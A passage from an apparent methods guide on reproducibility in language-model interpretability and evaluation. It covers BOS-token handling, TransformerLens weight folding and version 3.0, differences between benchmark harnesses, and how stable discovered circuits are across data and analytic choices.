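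The BOS token might also help explain why Liu's two tables give different accuracy gaps for Pythia-1B, if the two experiments used different libraries. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tables differ even more for Llama-3.2-1B, which gets a BOS token by default in both libraries. Once Liu releases the code, anyone can check whether the patching experiment used a BOS token by printing the first few token IDs.

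### Checking the final token IDs

The best place to check is just before the model runs, after any chat template, tokenizer and padding have done their work. This function takes one prompt's final IDs and its attention mask, which has a 1 for each token that the model may use and a 0 for padding:

```python
def check_start(ids, mask, bos, expected):
    kept = [i for i, m in enumerate(mask) if m]
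    seen = [ids[i] for i in kept]
    assert seen.count(bos) == expected     # 0 or 1
    assert expected == 0 or seen[0] == bos
    return kept[0]      # where the prompt starts
```

For Llama, `expected` should normally be 1. For Pythia, it depends on whether the researcher chooses to add a BOS token, and the function requires them to decide. If a model uses the same token for BOS and end-of-text, the count is valid only for prompts without end-of-text markers.

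A missing BOS token often comes from reusing code. The label check encodes the prompt without special tokens to compare IDs, so those IDs lack the BOS token that Llama expects. If a script then runs the model on them, `check_start` finds no BOS token and stops.

Chat templates often lead to a doubled BOS token, because many write the BOS marker into the text and the tokenizer then adds another in front. Encoding the finished text with `add_special_tokens=False` prevents this. For Llama-3.2-1B, Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS token raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.27, about half the increase from having no BOS token at all. With eight copies, the loss was 3.92.

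A second BOS token could distort a comparison between raw and templated prompts. Liu found accuracy gaps of 52 to 87 points in two instruction-tuned models with raw prompts, but only 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with its chat template. Liu doesn't mention checking for a second BOS token. One extra token probably can't explain such a large reduction, but the check would rule it out.

An extra BOS token can also appear in the middle of a prompt. Cerebras warns that if a tokenizer adds a BOS token by default, encoding a text in pieces adds one to each piece. The count in `check_start` also detects this.

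In activation patching, BOS can shift every position by one. Suppose each word and punctuation mark in "barks, fetches sticks: dog" is one token:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BOS | barks | , | fetches | sticks | : | dog | |
| With BOS | BOS | barks | , | fetches | sticks | : | dog |

If the researcher finds the label at index 5 without BOS and then patches index 5 in a run with BOS, they patch the colon before it. The code still runs and returns a plausible recovery. They can catch the error by decoding the token at the patched index in both the clean and corrupted prompts. Counting from the end avoids the shift if there is no padding there, so Liu's patch at the last token is safe from this error.

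Averages over positions need a different check, because the first position can dominate them. If the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10, the average length is 19.9, about twice the typical value. The first position can also dominate an average activation vector, which would affect any experiment that replaces activations with their mean. Removing tokens with the BOS ID isn't enough, because the first word can have the same large activations when there is no BOS token. The researcher should leave out the position at the index that `check_start` returns and report whether the average changes.

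When prompts in a batch differ in length, the program may put padding tokens in front of the shorter ones, so index 0 is padding instead of the start of the prompt. TransformerLens uses the end-of-text token as padding if the tokenizer has no padding token, so padding and BOS can have the same ID. A mask that hides every token with that ID would also hide BOS. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, its own mask treats only the unbroken run at the padded end as padding. If you use a different mask, `check_start` fails when the mask hides BOS or leaves padding visible in front of it.

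### Native or uniform handling

Native handling starts each prompt the way the model's own tokenizer does, which is usually closest to how the model was trained. The model whose loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 shows how much this can matter. Native handling also tests the model as most people use it.

Handling the BOS token uniformly gives every model the same kind of start. Otherwise, in a comparison of Llama and Pythia, the attention sink is BOS in Llama's prompt but the first word of the first demonstration in Pythia's. If Pythia then made less use of that demonstration, the cause might be the missing token rather than the model. However, uniform handling may give some models an input they never saw in training.

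The evidence suggests that adding a token is safer than removing one. In Barbero and colleagues' model without a BOS token, putting the end-of-text marker first changed the loss by only 0.01, but that model's training data had contained the marker between documents. A marker that never appeared in training could have unpredictable effects, so handling all models the same way is safest when each model's training data contained its marker at the start of a text or between documents.

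Neither convention seems better in itself. Peng and colleagues trained otherwise identical models of about 1.4 billion weights with and without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. After 100 billion training tokens, their scores were within 0.2 points of each other on five benchmarks and 1.1 points apart on a sixth.

Native handling is the right default for claims about how a released model behaves and for comparisons with its published scores. Uniform handling is better for comparing attention patterns or activations at matching positions in several models, and for scoring whole texts from the first word. A researcher who runs one model in two libraries should give both the same token IDs under either convention.

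If a result might depend on the choice, the researcher can run both versions and report the difference. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) did this for 20 models, because one tokenizer, Galactica's, had no special tokens. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. But it scored each text from the first token with BOS and from the second without it, so the two figures cover different tokens. Peng and colleagues scored the same tokens both times, which makes the comparison fair.

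For Liu's patching experiment, this would mean running Pythia-1B with and without BOS on the same 20 seeds and items, then bootstrapping the difference in recovery. Within each run, the clean and corrupted prompts must either both start with BOS or both omit it. If recovery is 98% without BOS and 96% with it, and the interval for the difference includes zero and excludes large changes, either version can go in the main text. If recovery is high in one version and much lower in the other, the claim about layers 7, 10 and 11 holds for only one kind of prompt.

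The same test needs more care with other models. For Llama, a prompt without BOS is an unfamiliar input, so a large difference would be weak evidence against a result that holds with the normal prompt. For Qwen3.5, the researcher has to choose a token to stand in for BOS and should report its ID.

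## Getting the same result from another framework or test harness

Two programs can load the same weights, receive the same token IDs and still return different logits. They may use different number formats or attention kernels, which changes the rounding. They may also use different settings. For example, a comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading a modified GPT-2 into TransformerLens. The code has to reset epsilon, a small constant in the model's normalisation layers, because TransformerLens overwrites the model's own value.

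Other differences are deliberate. For years, TransformerLens rewrote the weights of most models it loaded, to make them easier to analyse.

### How TransformerLens rewrites the weights

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. In Pythia models, a step called LayerNorm standardises this vector whenever a layer reads it. The library's notes on its methods, *further comments*, break LayerNorm into simple operations. For the residual stream x at one token, they come to:

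x₁ = x − mean(x)

x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)

x₃ = x₂ × w + b

Here w and b each contain one learned number per entry of the vector. The next layer multiplies x₃ by its own weights W and adds a bias B. TransformerLens can "fold" w and b into that layer by multiplying each row of W by the matching entry of w and adding bW to B.

Suppose one entry of x₂ is 0.5, its w is 2, its b is 0 and the matching weight in W is 3. The original model computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, then 1 × 3 = 3. The folded model has a single weight of 6 and computes 0.5 × 6 = 3. The result is the same, but a researcher who records the value between LayerNorm and the next layer gets 1 from the original model and 0.5 from the folded one.

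Centring relies on the subtraction in the first line. LayerNorm removes the mean of the residual stream every time the stream is read, so the mean never affects the output. TransformerLens therefore removes it from everything the layers write. If the residual stream is (1, 2, 6), its mean is 3 and the centred version is (−2, −1, 3). LayerNorm turns both into the same vector, although their lengths differ (6.4 and 3.7). According to the notes, it is unclear why removing this dimension is useful.

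With two further steps, the default processing comes to this:

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm into the next layer | Activations between the two | The next layer's output |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | The stream's mean, and so its length | What LayerNorm passes on |
| Centre the output weights | Every logit at a position, by the same amount | Probabilities and differences between logits |
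| Move the attention heads' value biases into the layer's bias | Each head's output, by a constant | The layer's total output |

The last step works because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value vector adds the same constant to the head's output, whatever the head attends to.

Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the residual stream would change what they compute. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the folding function's bias and centring options must be turned off for RMSNorm.

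This processing wouldn't change the final probabilities in exact arithmetic, but in practice it changes the rounding slightly. The difference matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny error can send a token to a different subnetwork. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of around 0.002 in the logit errors and suggests skipping the processing.

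### Which results carry over

An activation length published for one version of the weights doesn't apply to the other. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) may not transfer either, because it could have learned to use the mean that centring removes.

Patching is safer if both runs use the same version of the weights, raw or processed. When Liu copies an attention layer's output from the control run into the garden-path run, the residual stream changes by the same amount with either version, except for the mean, which LayerNorm discards. Recovery should therefore be the same for both versions, up to rounding. But an activation saved from one version and patched into the other can lack a constant or have the wrong scale.

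Zeroing a head gives different results in the two versions even without any copying. With raw weights, zeroing also removes the head's value bias. Processing moves that bias to the layer as a whole, so zeroing the head leaves it in place. Liu's results from zeroing heads in Pythia-1B therefore depend on how the model was loaded, although a few constants probably wouldn't change the main finding that P(dog) stayed near zero.

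Some analyses assume processed weights. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the output weights to estimate how strongly that component favours each label. The logit lens does the same with the residual stream partway through the model. Both need the final LayerNorm's w, which folding puts into the output weights. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions.

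### What version 3.0 changed

Until April 2026, the standard way to load a model in TransformerLens was `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, which ran the library's own implementation of the model and processed the weights by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes two problems with this design: every new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any departure from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug.

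TransformerBridge, the new loader, runs Hugging Face's implementation with its raw weights and adds the points where researchers read or change activations. It supported 48 architectures at release. Researchers who want the old processing now have to ask for it:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("EleutherAI/pythia-1b")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Adding `no_processing=True` to the second call keeps the raw weights and only makes the old activation names available. Without it, the call changes the weights in place, and only reloading the model restores the raw ones.

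HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3. Larson said the project intended to remove it in the next major version but had not yet made this official. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* states that the next major version will remove it.

A researcher who switches to the new loader without the second line gets nearly the same accuracies but different activations. A paper should therefore give the library version, the loader and the processing settings. Liu gives none of these. The preprint appeared a month after version 3.0, so the experiments could have used either loader.

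### Porting an experiment step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to move Liu's Pythia experiment from TransformerLens to Hugging Face Transformers. Comparing only the final recovery would show that something differs, but not what. It is easier to start with the inputs:

1. Save the token IDs from the old program and feed them to the new one. Passing strings would let each library apply its own BOS default.
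2. Run both in float32 with the same attention implementation, one prompt at a time.
3. Compare the log probabilities of the labels.
4. If they differ, compare activations layer by layer and find the first difference.
5. Compare the published metric, using a tolerance written down beforehand.

For the second step, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends "eager" attention, Hugging Face's plain implementation, because faster kernels can hide bugs. Bergson is a library that computes a gradient for each example, and its *Numerical Stability* documentation also attributes gradients that change when examples share a batch to such kernels. Bergson includes a command that tries increasingly strict settings and reports which ones a model needs.

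The third step uses log probabilities because centring the output weights shifts all the logits. If one program gives "dog" 11.5 and "cat" 10.5, and the other gives 4.0 and 3.0, the logits differ by 7.5 but the model's preference is the same. This code makes the comparison for prompts without padding at the end:

```python
def label_logprobs(logits, ids):
    return logits[:, -1].double().log_softmax(-1)[:, ids]

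diff = label_logprobs(a, ids) - label_logprobs(b, ids)
print(diff.abs().max())
```

For the fourth step, both programs should first use unprocessed weights, which the old loader provides through `from_pretrained_no_processing`. If the activations match without processing but the probabilities differ with it, the processing causes the difference. If the residual stream already differs before the first layer, the likely causes are the token IDs or the embeddings. If it first differs after an attention layer, the attention mask, position encoding and epsilon are worth checking.

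A small difference may come from a bug or from accumulated rounding, and its size alone doesn't show which. TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison in float64. Float64 is about 500 million times more precise than float32, so a difference caused by rounding almost disappears, while one caused by a wrong epsilon or mask remains.

A researcher can use the metric to set the tolerance for the last step before comparing results, which makes it harder to excuse whatever difference appears. If P(dog) is 0.431, a change of 0.001 in its log probability moves it by 0.00043. With Liu's average gap of 0.395 between the control and corrupted runs, that changes recovery by about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher could accept a difference of that size in average recovery and investigate anything larger. For accuracy, the rule could allow a label to change only on items where the two labels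 were almost tied.

### The two frameworks in Liu's study

Liu used TransformerLens in float32 for Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and Transformers in float16 with eager attention for Llama-3.2-3B and the Qwen models. The TransformerLens setup was for "mechanistic analysis", so Liu may have measured the two 1B models' accuracy in either library.

The comparison between the two Llama models is the most open to question, because readers could attribute the difference to size alone. In the garden-path condition, the 1B model scored 0% and the 3B model scored 12%. If Liu measured both accuracies in the listed setups, the two runs differed in framework and precision as well as model size.

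Precision is an unlikely explanation, though, because rounding mostly affects near-ties, and after eight "cat" demonstrations "dog" usually scores far lower than "cat". Both libraries also add a BOS token to Llama prompts by default. Running the 1B model in Transformers with float16 on the same token IDs would settle the question in minutes.

The same doubt applies to accuracy comparisons between Pythia and Qwen, where the BOS token could also differ. It doesn't apply to the contrast between Pythia's 98.4% recovery from three layers and Llama-3.2-1B's 41.9%, because Liu ran both models in TransformerLens with float32.

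### Three scores for one test

A test harness is software that builds a benchmark's prompts, runs the model and scores the answers. Two harnesses can give the same model very different scores, even if the model produces identical logits for identical input in both, because they format the questions and score the answers differently.

This became widely known in 2023, when LLaMA-65B's MMLU score on Hugging Face's public leaderboard was far below the one its developers had published. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (Hugging Face, 2023) traced the gap to the harness. The model scored about 64% with the benchmark's original code and nearly the same with Stanford's HELM harness, but about 49% with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used.

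The prompts differed slightly, and so did the scoring rules. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM required the right letter to be the most probable of all tokens. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both letter and text. Falcon-40B scored about 53% under EleutherAI's version and beat LLaMA-65B, but it lost under the other two. EleutherAI later changed its code to follow the original.

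In 2024, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who work on the lm-evaluation-harness, advised researchers to publish their exact prompts, code and model outputs, and to avoid copying scores from papers that used another implementation. The harness gives each task a version number, which changes when a revision could affect scores.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a standard for evaluating models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It specifies the prompt format, five demonstrations for each task and the rule for handling answers of different lengths. It also puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter is the same token there as in the answer.

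OLMES scores each model in two ways and keeps the higher score. In one, the prompt lists the options and the model chooses a letter. In the other, the prompt leaves out the options, and the harness compares the probabilities of the answer texts. Small models often can't use the letters even when they have learned something about the answer, while larger models usually do better with letters, so using either method alone would put some models at a disadvantage.

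### Twelve models in 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured how much such choices matter for recent models. Twelve instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters each answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks in 26 configurations, without demonstrations. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt styles with six orders of the options. In these, the model wrote an answer and a script searched it for a letter or digit. The other two left the options out of the prompt and compared the average log probability per token of each answer text.

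For the average model, 85% of the answers that were right in the reference configuration (plain letters, original order) were wrong in at least one other. Gemma 4 31B scored 88% in the reference configuration, but anywhere from 31% to 89% across all 26. A typical configuration reversed about 29% of the 66 possible pairs of models compared with the reference ranking. The winner depended mainly on the prompt style:

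| Prompt style | Winner | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, as in "A." | Gemma 4 31B in all six orders | 87% to 89% |
| Letters, as in "(A)" | Gemma 4 31B in all six orders | 81% to 82% |
| Digits | Qwen3-14B in all six orders | 60% to 63% |
| Longer instruction, with letters | Gemma 4 31B in four orders, Qwen3-14B in two | 74% to 75% |
| Options hidden | Llama-3.3-70B once, Mixtral-8x7B once | 61% |

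The last row is close to a tie, with leads of one and three questions, but with digits Qwen3-14B led by at least 91 questions.

Parupudi also varied one choice at a time, keeping the others as in the reference configuration, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every variant. The models' average accuracy in the reference configuration was 75%. It fell to 60% when a model had to be right in all six option orders, to 40% for all four prompt styles, and to 31% for both scoring methods. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, even though evaluators often leave it out of their papers.

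That comparison changes two things at once, since the configurations with the new scoring method also hide the answer options. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" is hard to answer without seeing the options. The result shows that the two changes together matter, but not how much of the effect comes from the scoring method.

Part of the effect of prompt style may come from the script that extracts the answers. It allows eight tokens and marks an answer wrong if it finds no valid label. It also converts the text to capitals before looking for A, B, C or D, so the word "a" counts as the letter A. A model that would have given the right answer can lose the point if it begins with a sentence. Parupudi's published records include the number of unreadable answers for each question, so anyone can check how much of the fall from 88% to 60% comes from them.

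Another of Parupudi's results is less damaging to leaderboards than it sounds. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the reference ranking came from questions that at least one of the two models got right in some configurations and wrong in others. On the remaining, stable questions, each pair was tied or within one question of a tie. Parupudi infers that the stable questions don't support the order of neighbouring models.

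But a real difference in ability would produce the same pattern. Each of the four options comes first in at least one of the six orders, so a model that knows nothing and always picks the first option would be sometimes right and sometimes wrong on every question. Even if it were compared with a model that is always right, the entire gap would come from unstable questions. Random guessing has a similar effect, because the chance of being wrong 26 times in a row is only 0.75²⁶, or about 0.06%. The reversals in the ranking are better evidence, since they don't depend on this way of dividing the questions.

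### One agreed configuration or several

The case for a standard like OLMES is that without one, scores from two laboratories can't be compared, and a laboratory can try several harnesses and publish the score that favours its model. In Parupudi's grid, Mixtral-8x7B's developers could have moved it from eleventh place to first by choosing the configuration. An agreed configuration prevents this and needs only one run per model.

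Critics reply that a choice is still arbitrary when everyone agrees on it. Fixing the harness, like fixing the seed, gives everyone the same number but doesn't show how much that number depends on the choice. If the field had settled on digits, Qwen3-14B would be the best of these twelve models, and the leaderboard would not show that using letters reverses the result. Parupudi therefore recommends publishing the range of scores along with every detail of the harness.

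Which side is right depends on how often the order of two models changes between configurations that both sides accept, and Parupudi's data give a mixed answer:

| Higher model in the reference ranking | Lower model | Lead in points | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 0 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 8 of 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 1 of 26 |
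| Gemma 4 31B | Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 8 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 21 of 26 |

One configuration would have been enough to rank the first pair, and nearly enough to rank the third. The lead in the second pair was larger than in the third, but the order still reversed in eight configurations, so the size of a lead doesn't reliably predict whether it will hold.

Some of these reversals would disappear under OLMES. A model that does badly when the options are hidden keeps its score from the version with letters, so the two configurations that put Mixtral and Llama on top would no longer hurt Gemma. The choice between letters and digits would still matter, because OLMES always uses letters. Supporters could fairly answer that letters are the usual format and that models should be tested on it. Rescoring the digit results by comparing the probabilities of the four digits could show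 whether they reflect knowledge or only unreadable answers.

Published rankings can sensibly use the agreed configuration for their main result because it allows comparison with other papers. A claim that one model is better than another also needs results from a few alternative configurations, chosen before the researcher sees any scores. Four or five extra runs, instead of 26, would have exposed most of the reversals in Parupudi's grid.

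Claims about a large effect within one model are less likely to change with the framework or test harness. In Liu's test of five prompt formats on three Pythia models, garden-path accuracy was 0% in all fifteen combinations.

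## Whether a circuit survives other data and other analytic choices

Even if Liu's patching experiment repeated bit for bit, used the right tokens and had a narrow interval over seeds, its result could still depend on a choice that another researcher would make differently, such as the metric. Suppose P(dog) is 0.50 in the control run, 0.01 in the garden-path run and 0.10 after patching. Measured by probability, recovery is 0.09 / 0.49, or 18%. Another researcher might instead use the difference between the logits for "dog" and "cat", as Zhang and Nanda recommend. If these are the only two possible answers, the differences in the three runs are 0, −4.6 and −2.2, and recovery is 52%.

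Both figures come from the same three runs. The researcher who got 18% would probably conclude that the patched component matters little, and the one who got 52% that it accounts for about half the effect. Repeating the runs exactly or adding seeds wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because each researcher would apply the same analysis to every run and only become more confident in their own figure.

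The problem is worse when the result is a circuit, because finding one takes a whole series of such choices.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

Circuit-discovery methods treat a model as a network of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, joined by connections called edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual version of this network. A typical method scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. For an edge e and a prompt x, the score is

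S(e, x) = metric with e patched from the corrupted prompt − metric on the clean prompt

The target is the average of S over every prompt the task could include. A researcher has only a sample of prompts, so both the average score and the circuit are estimates. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should report the circuit's uncertainty as they would for any other estimate.

Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, so most researchers use an approximation such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the metric. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

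Méloux and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, so edges whose true scores differ by 5% can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

A swap changes the circuit only if it happens at the cutoff. Suppose a method keeps the top three of these five edges:

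| Edge | Average score, first dataset | Average score, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.50 |

No score moves by more than 0.03, but the circuit changes from A, B and C to A, D and E. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

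J = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Here J is 1/5, or 0.2. J ranges from 0, for circuits with no edge in common, to 1, for identical circuits. Two circuits of equal size with a J of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it has to complete a range of years with a later year, and in the agreement task, it has to choose a singular or plural verb. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

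For each combination, they ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets drawn from the original prompts. They also ran it on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
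| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The paper's overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, but the paraphrase average covers only five combinations. On those five, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap does even worse when all three are compared on the same combinations.

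Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for the agreement task meets this criterion, and it seems to consist of a single edge.

The 0.8 bar is also harder for small circuits to reach. If two circuits of k edges differ by one swapped edge, their index is (k − 1) / (k + 1), which is 0.94 for 30 edges but 0.71 for six. The IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings, so one or two swaps could lower their index below 0.8. A paper that reports the index should therefore also give the number of edges.

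Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which better scoring or more prompts might fix, from non-identifiability, where several circuits meet the criteria equally well and even unlimited data wouldn't narrow them to one. Their experiments measure only instability, which doesn't prove that the model has no single right circuit. Liu's search over layers hints at non-identifiability, because at least two combinations of three layers raised P(dog) above its control value.

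### Why the bootstrap circuits agree least

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than generating new prompts does. Duplicates are an obvious possible explanation. A large bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, and its average is as noisy as an average over half as many different prompts.

Duplicate prompts make two bootstrap datasets differ more, but drawing on the same original prompts makes them more alike. These effects cancel almost exactly for an average, so the averages of two bootstrap datasets differ about as much as those of two fresh datasets of the same size. Duplicates alone therefore shouldn't lower circuit overlap by much.

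A difference in the number of prompts is a more likely explanation. Méloux and colleagues don't give their dataset sizes, but *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that overlap rose steadily with the number of images used to find circuits in vision models.

The experiments also seem to have differed in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error (the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) was 66% with bootstrap datasets but 15% with fresh ones and 16% with paraphrases. Duplicate prompts in the bootstrap datasets could hardly cause such a large difference. It is therefore too early to conclude, as Méloux and colleagues do, that circuits are less sensitive to new wording than to sampling noise.

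The mix of templates in a dataset could also matter, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates activate different circuits in the same model. When a dataset mixes templates, their proportions vary slightly between resamples, which shifts the average scores. The paper therefore analysed each template separately. It also avoided duplicates by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000. Under these conditions, circuits found with CEAP, a new scoring method, were more stable than those found with EAP-IG and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so some of the instability comes from the scoring method.

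A direct test would compare bootstrap datasets of 1,000 prompts with fresh datasets of 1,000 and 500 prompts, all using the same templates. If the circuits from the bootstrap datasets overlap about as much as those from the fresh datasets of 1,000, the gap in the table came from the set-up.

### Changing the settings on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama. On Greater-Than, one configuration differed from the most typical one by taking the median of the scores instead of their sum and by replacing activations with those from the corrupted prompt instead of average ones. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086. On IOI, changing how the method computed gradients produced a circuit that had an index of 0.071 with the typical one.

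The Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges and must have shared three, because the index was 0.086, or 3/35. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one.

All five IOI configurations that patched in activations from the corrupted prompt gave circuits with an error of 69%, although the circuits ranged from 3 to 12 edges. If such different circuits all do equally badly, probably none of them reproduces much of the model's behaviour. Disagreement between circuits that fail to reproduce that behaviour is weaker evidence against circuit discovery than disagreement between circuits that succeed.

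The results for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than are more encouraging. Across 330 circuits, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. But only a few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The paper's table lists four, while a caption gives seven.

Earlier work had already shown that patching is sensitive to such choices. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to its tokens and swapping in a different word, and found that the choice could change which components seemed important.

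Méloux and colleagues extended this by varying the noise strength in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that overlap between circuits was most erratic around 0.2. Weak and strong noise remove different amounts of information, so experiments at different strengths measure slightly different things. The researchers recommend finding circuits at several strengths and reporting how the circuits change.

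### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined such choices systematically for GPT-2 small on IOI. The study varied seven things:

- the method that scores the edges
- what replaces the activation of a removed edge
- how the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones
- the metric
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
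- the seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations of options that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. The Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits had a mean of 0.14 and a median of 0.04.

Mahale also wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, stating which layers are responsible and how widely the behaviour is spread. Pairs of circuits led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by the late layers (28%).

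Using the same metric throughout would reduce the disagreement from 73% to 59%, while using the same seed would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points. In this study, then, the sample of prompts mattered much less than the analytic choices. This is direct evidence for trying other analyses before running more seeds, at least for claims as coarse as these.

The mean Jaccard index of 0.14 is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.001, and 18% of the pairs had these sizes. Even if every smaller circuit had lain entirely inside every larger one, the mean would have been only about 0.29, about twice the observed value.

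Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes, and their claims differed 68% of the time, less often than the claims from discovered circuits, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and feed-forward layers and so always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Discovered circuits therefore carry real information, but more than a quarter of pairs still disagree even when the claims name only the layers.

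About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits that small were about 50% accurate at identifying the right name, no better than chance. Most researchers who saw that result would reject the circuit and adjust the threshold. Repeating the comparison with only circuits that reach, say, 90% accuracy would be a fairer test of what careful analysts would report.

The study covers one model and one task, as Mahale acknowledges. A replication on Pythia-160M has a registered plan but no results yet. The surviving circuits are also unevenly spread across the four metrics, with 52% coming from one of them.

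### Different edges with the same function

Defenders of circuit discovery can argue that differences in edges between circuits may not matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits with an overlap index as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. Overlap also hardly predicted whether a circuit found on one kind of input would work on another.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits for two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, using two random draws of examples, and built steering vectors from them, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Between draws, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for the other, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction). The vectors average over many parts of the circuit, so a few different edges have little effect on them.

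A low Jaccard index can also mean that the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. For IOI, the median containment across seeds was 0.93, while the median Jaccard index was 0.53.

Mahale's results fit this reply less well. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, which means they agreed almost exactly as often as expected by chance. A kappa this low is unsurprising for the ten-edge circuits, since guesses would also agree only about as often as chance predicts. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and mostly made their mistakes on different prompts.

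Low overlap between two circuits therefore doesn't by itself show that they represent different mechanisms. Before claiming that they do, a researcher has to run each circuit on the data used to find the other and compare their outputs.

### Leaving out the borderline components

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with instability by keeping only components that nearly every sample of the data selects. Their method can use any discovery algorithm:

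1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a probability of 60% in the main image experiments.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that its inclusion rate is above 95%. Reject it if the same is true of its exclusion rate, and otherwise abstain.

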